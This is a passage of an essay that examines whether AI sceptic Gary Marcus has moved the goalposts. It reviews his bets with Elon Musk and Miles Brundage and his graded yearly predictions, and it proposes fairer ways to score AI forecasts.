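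This is a strong argument against anyone who once set such a condition and has since forgotten it. But Aaronson named no critic, and the person he describes is a composite. If one sceptic dismissed chess and another dismissed theorem-proving, neither has moved the goalposts. To test the accusation fairly, we need one person's written commitments, and Gary Marcus has published many.

### Five tests for Elon Musk

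At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't happen. He defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations.
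- Read a novel and reliably answer the same kinds of questions, going beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together.
- Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

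Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and entrepreneur, matched the stake (Marcus and Wadhwa, Fortune, 2022). Others joined in and the offer grew to $500,000, but Musk didn't accept it.

Marcus didn't specify how many proofs AI would have to convert, and "in 2029" could mean the beginning or the end of the year, so users of the prediction site Manifold had to set their own criteria. One user, who created the market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, decided that converting 75% of the proofs posted that year on the main preprint server for mathematics would be enough. Another, who created *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, planned to go by "general consensus" and chose not to bet because that was so vague.

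In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to pass all three tests. He called this a clarification, and it fits his original argument that the tests were about generality. But it also makes the challenge harder, and anyone who had accepted the offer in 2022 could have objected.

The tests also apply to any AI, not just deep learning. If a neurosymbolic hybrid passed all five, Marcus would be wrong about the date but could still be right about neural networks. He had told Musk that the field would need to move past its heavy dependence on deep learning to reach AGI by the end of the decade.

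### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that autumn. They set out the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, in the opinion of judges they both accept. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, so the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he has at least a 91% chance of winning. Both promised to give their stakes to charities the winner chooses.

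Four of the tasks come from the letter to Musk. Marcus and Brundage left out the letter's kitchen task, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They added writing biographies and obituaries without hallucinations, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours. The last three tasks are to produce, with little or no human involvement, Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".

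This is a much higher bar. An AI that did everything else on the list would have completed only seven tasks, so it would still need to write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. One of Marcus's readers told him that hardly any people can do these things and that he had probably got a good deal. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, they gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of his original five tasks before 2030. The later deadline explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

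Raising the standard wasn't moving the goalposts in the sense defined above, because AI hadn't yet met the old standard and Brundage agreed to the new one. Marcus and Brundage both accepted that doing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but that doesn't mean doing only seven would be strong evidence against it.

They also amended two tasks. The biographies now have to match New York Times obituaries in length and quality, which if anything makes that task harder. The proof task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI has to convert 20 of 20 papers from different areas, but only papers that rely on mathematics already, or nearly, in formal libraries.

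### How many of the tasks can AI do?

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The judges haven't ruled, so this is only one side's opinion, and at least three of the tasks are open to dispute.

His verdict is hardest to defend for the proof task. By then Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In November it helped write the Riemann proof directly in Lean, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. These successes make "approximately zero" look out of date, though they don't guarantee 20 out of 20 on the agreed test.

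It is less clear whether AI has met the bet's condition on video games. Later in September, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but those games are small puzzles on a grid, and the bet requires an AI to play almost any new game. No AI has yet won NetHack.

The discovery task will probably cause the most argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a run of remarkable November results, but notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The bet also limits each task to something like $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but Aaronson estimated that OpenAI had spent at least $15 million on Navier–Stokes. The judges would also have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

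The evidence on code and legal briefs is indirect. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October study that found coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it. People would presumably spend less time reviewing code if they could trust it to be free of bugs, but few human programmers could promise 10,000 bug-free lines either. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes research based on documented AI hallucinations in court cases. Those cases show that some lawyers file bad briefs, but the best available system might still be able to write a good one.

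Cooking is the clearest remaining failure. Rodney Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was close to 1% as productive as a person.

### Marcus's yearly forecasts

Marcus also publishes forecasts for the coming year and grades them himself. He sorted those in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* by confidence, with 17 in the highest group. A year later, in his forecasts for 2026, he counted 16 of those 17 as correct.

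That record is less impressive than it sounds, because nine of the 17 predictions were that something would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or low profits. Anyone who expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have got most of them right. His forecast that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025 deserves more credit, because Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside review, rated Musk's forecast "mostly false".

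Marcus has sometimes been too generous in grading his own predictions. In his March 2024 review of the Nautilus essay, he wrote that safe autonomous driving had "still no commercial rollout", although Waymo had been running driverless taxis near Phoenix since October 2020. But he has also admitted mistakes. He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding, and after it raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He also conceded that AI-generated misinformation had so far done less harm than he had feared.

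For 2026 he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, that home robots would be mostly demonstrations, and that AI would be an election issue in the midterms for the first time. The law firm WilmerHale described AI as newly prominent in the November elections. He also expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of a bubble, but he said valuations might rise before they fell and gave no date for the fall, so it is hard to see what would count against that forecast.

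Another of his bets, with Nathan Young, is about Waymo's robotaxis against Tesla's. Metaculus (2025) lists it as closing on 31 December 2026.

The table brings these commitments together. "Disputed" means that there is serious evidence on both sides.

| Made | For | Task or forecast, abridged | Status in late 2026 | Source for status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2024 | 2029; end of 2027 | Understand a new film or novel | Unsolved according to Marcus; no ruling | Marcus |
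| 2022 | 2029 | Cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Not done | Brooks, quoted by Marcus |
| 2022 and 2024 | 2029; end of 2027 | Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Not shown; people still review AI's code | AI Forecast Ledger |
| 2022 and 2024 | 2029; end of 2027 | Convert proofs into checkable form | **Disputed**; done for Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic; Marcus disagrees |
| 2024 | End of 2027 | Write biographies without hallucinations | Unsolved according to Marcus; no ruling | Marcus |
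| 2024 | End of 2027 | Master almost any new video game | **Disputed**; near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize; Marcus disagrees |
| 2024 | End of 2027 | Write legal briefs without invented cases | Not shown; hallucinations have reached courts | Stanford HAI |
| 2024 | End of 2027 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays | Unsolved according to Marcus; no ruling | Marcus |
| 2024 | End of 2027 | Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | **Disputed**; major theorems, often with human guidance | VentureBeat |
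| December 2022 | GPT-4 | It will still hallucinate | Right | OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement |
| March 2024 | End of 2024 | No massive advance on GPT-4 | **Disputed**, because of o1 and o3 | Marcus concedes "a possible asterisk" for o3 |
| December 2024 | 2025 | No AGI | Right | *2025 in AI predictions*, on Musk's opposite forecast |
| December 2024 | 2025 | No system does more than four of the ten tasks | Right, by his own count | Marcus |
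| December 2025 | 2026 | AI is an issue in the midterms | Right | WilmerHale |
| 2025 | End of 2026 | Bet on Waymo against Tesla | Not yet settled | Metaculus |

### Does the charge stick?

Most of the tests in the table haven't changed. The film, the novel, the code and the proofs have been on Marcus's list since 2022, and he still cites them. So far, he hasn't replaced a test after AI passed it. He comes closest with the proof task, where he hasn't acknowledged how far AI has come, though he hasn't named a new task to replace it.

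Informal remarks are harder to score. For example, an October 2022 exchange between Marcus and the researcher Christian Szegedy resurfaced in October 2026. Szegedy works on autoformalization, which TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) describes as using AI to translate human-readable mathematics into machine-verifiable logic. Autoformalization is the last of the five tasks in the letter to Musk. But an old argument is evidence of moved goalposts only if it set a definite task and threshold in advance, as the bet with Brundage does.

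Marcus's best reply is that his central claim hasn't changed. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning should be "one tool among many", and he quoted the passage in his letter to Musk. He has never said that deep learning is useless or that AGI is impossible, so people who accuse him of retreating from those positions are wrong.

In his reply, Marcus doesn't explain why his confidence has stayed so high. He used particular failures, including the prompts that Scott Alexander reran, as evidence that deep learning needed something more. Newer systems overcame many of those failures, which weakened his evidence and should have lowered his confidence at least a little. In 2024 he rebuked an OpenAI employee for suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, but when the proof appeared, he didn't say whether it had changed his mind about anything.

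A claim is also easy to keep unchanged if no result could refute it, and none of Marcus's tests could show that deep learning needs no supplement.

Other sceptics have backed down. In March 2025 Daniel Litt mocked predictions that AI would soon do everything better than people, and the discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

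### Enthusiasts change their terms too

Marcus makes the same accusation against Musk. In April 2024, Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. The offer soon grew to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered another million, and by his account Musk has never replied to either offer. Marcus says Musk "quietly" pushed back the date. Musk also changed the task, since the new forecast explicitly excludes physical work.

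Others in the industry have also predicted dates badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September, and only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Five is a small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

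Some of these forecasts missed narrowly. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but another OpenAI system solved one the following September. His forecast was closer to what happened than the view that such problems were decades out of reach.

Companies have also been flexible about what AGI means. Marcus predicted that in 2025 people would weaken the definition or put it in financial terms. The Information had just reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, which a company could earn without building anything as capable as a person. As 2026 approached, Gizmodo described the industry as moving away from the term altogether. Some researchers said their goals had become loftier, but Gizmodo's simpler explanation was that language models couldn't reach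 AGI. The change of vocabulary is poor evidence that they can't, because companies also have legal and commercial reasons for choosing their words.

The meaning of "scaling" has widened in a similar way since the 2020 scaling laws, which covered only text prediction. Supporters now often include reinforcement learning, long reasoning and sometimes the use of tools. The wider meaning is reasonable because these methods do improve with more computation, but if any system that uses more computation counts as scaling, no result could count against the claim that scaling works. Someone who said in 2022 that bigger text predictors would be enough can't claim o3 as proof.

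### A fair way to keep score

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how precise a bet's terms can be. In August 2026, a group that includes the philosopher William MacAskill bet against two opponents, one of them the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if real US GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. It staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it would break even on average if its chance of winning were 20%. GDP figures will settle the bet, so it doesn't need judges, as a bet on whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar would.

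Not every claim about intelligence fits a number like that, but forecasters can at least state a probability. A standard way to mark it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. McLau's 60% forecast scores 0.36, whereas a forecaster who had been certain would score 1. Marcus's "high confidence" can't be marked in this way without a number. His average would also need comparing with that of someone who simply predicted that nothing would change, and so would an enthusiast's with someone who assumed that recent trends would continue.

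Vaguer claims are still worth checking if someone chooses a sensible measure and applies it openly. Luu did this in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Zitron, a widely cited sceptic, had called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025, and by 30% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

The rules should also cover which systems count, whether they may use tools and how much human help they may have, since people argue about these points afterwards. Marcus and Brundage dealt with several of them in their bet, but they didn't write down what either would change his mind about if he lost. Marcus loses $2,000 if AI does eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage loses $20,000 if it doesn't. After losing, Marcus could still maintain that deep learning needed supplementing, and Brundage that AGI is close.
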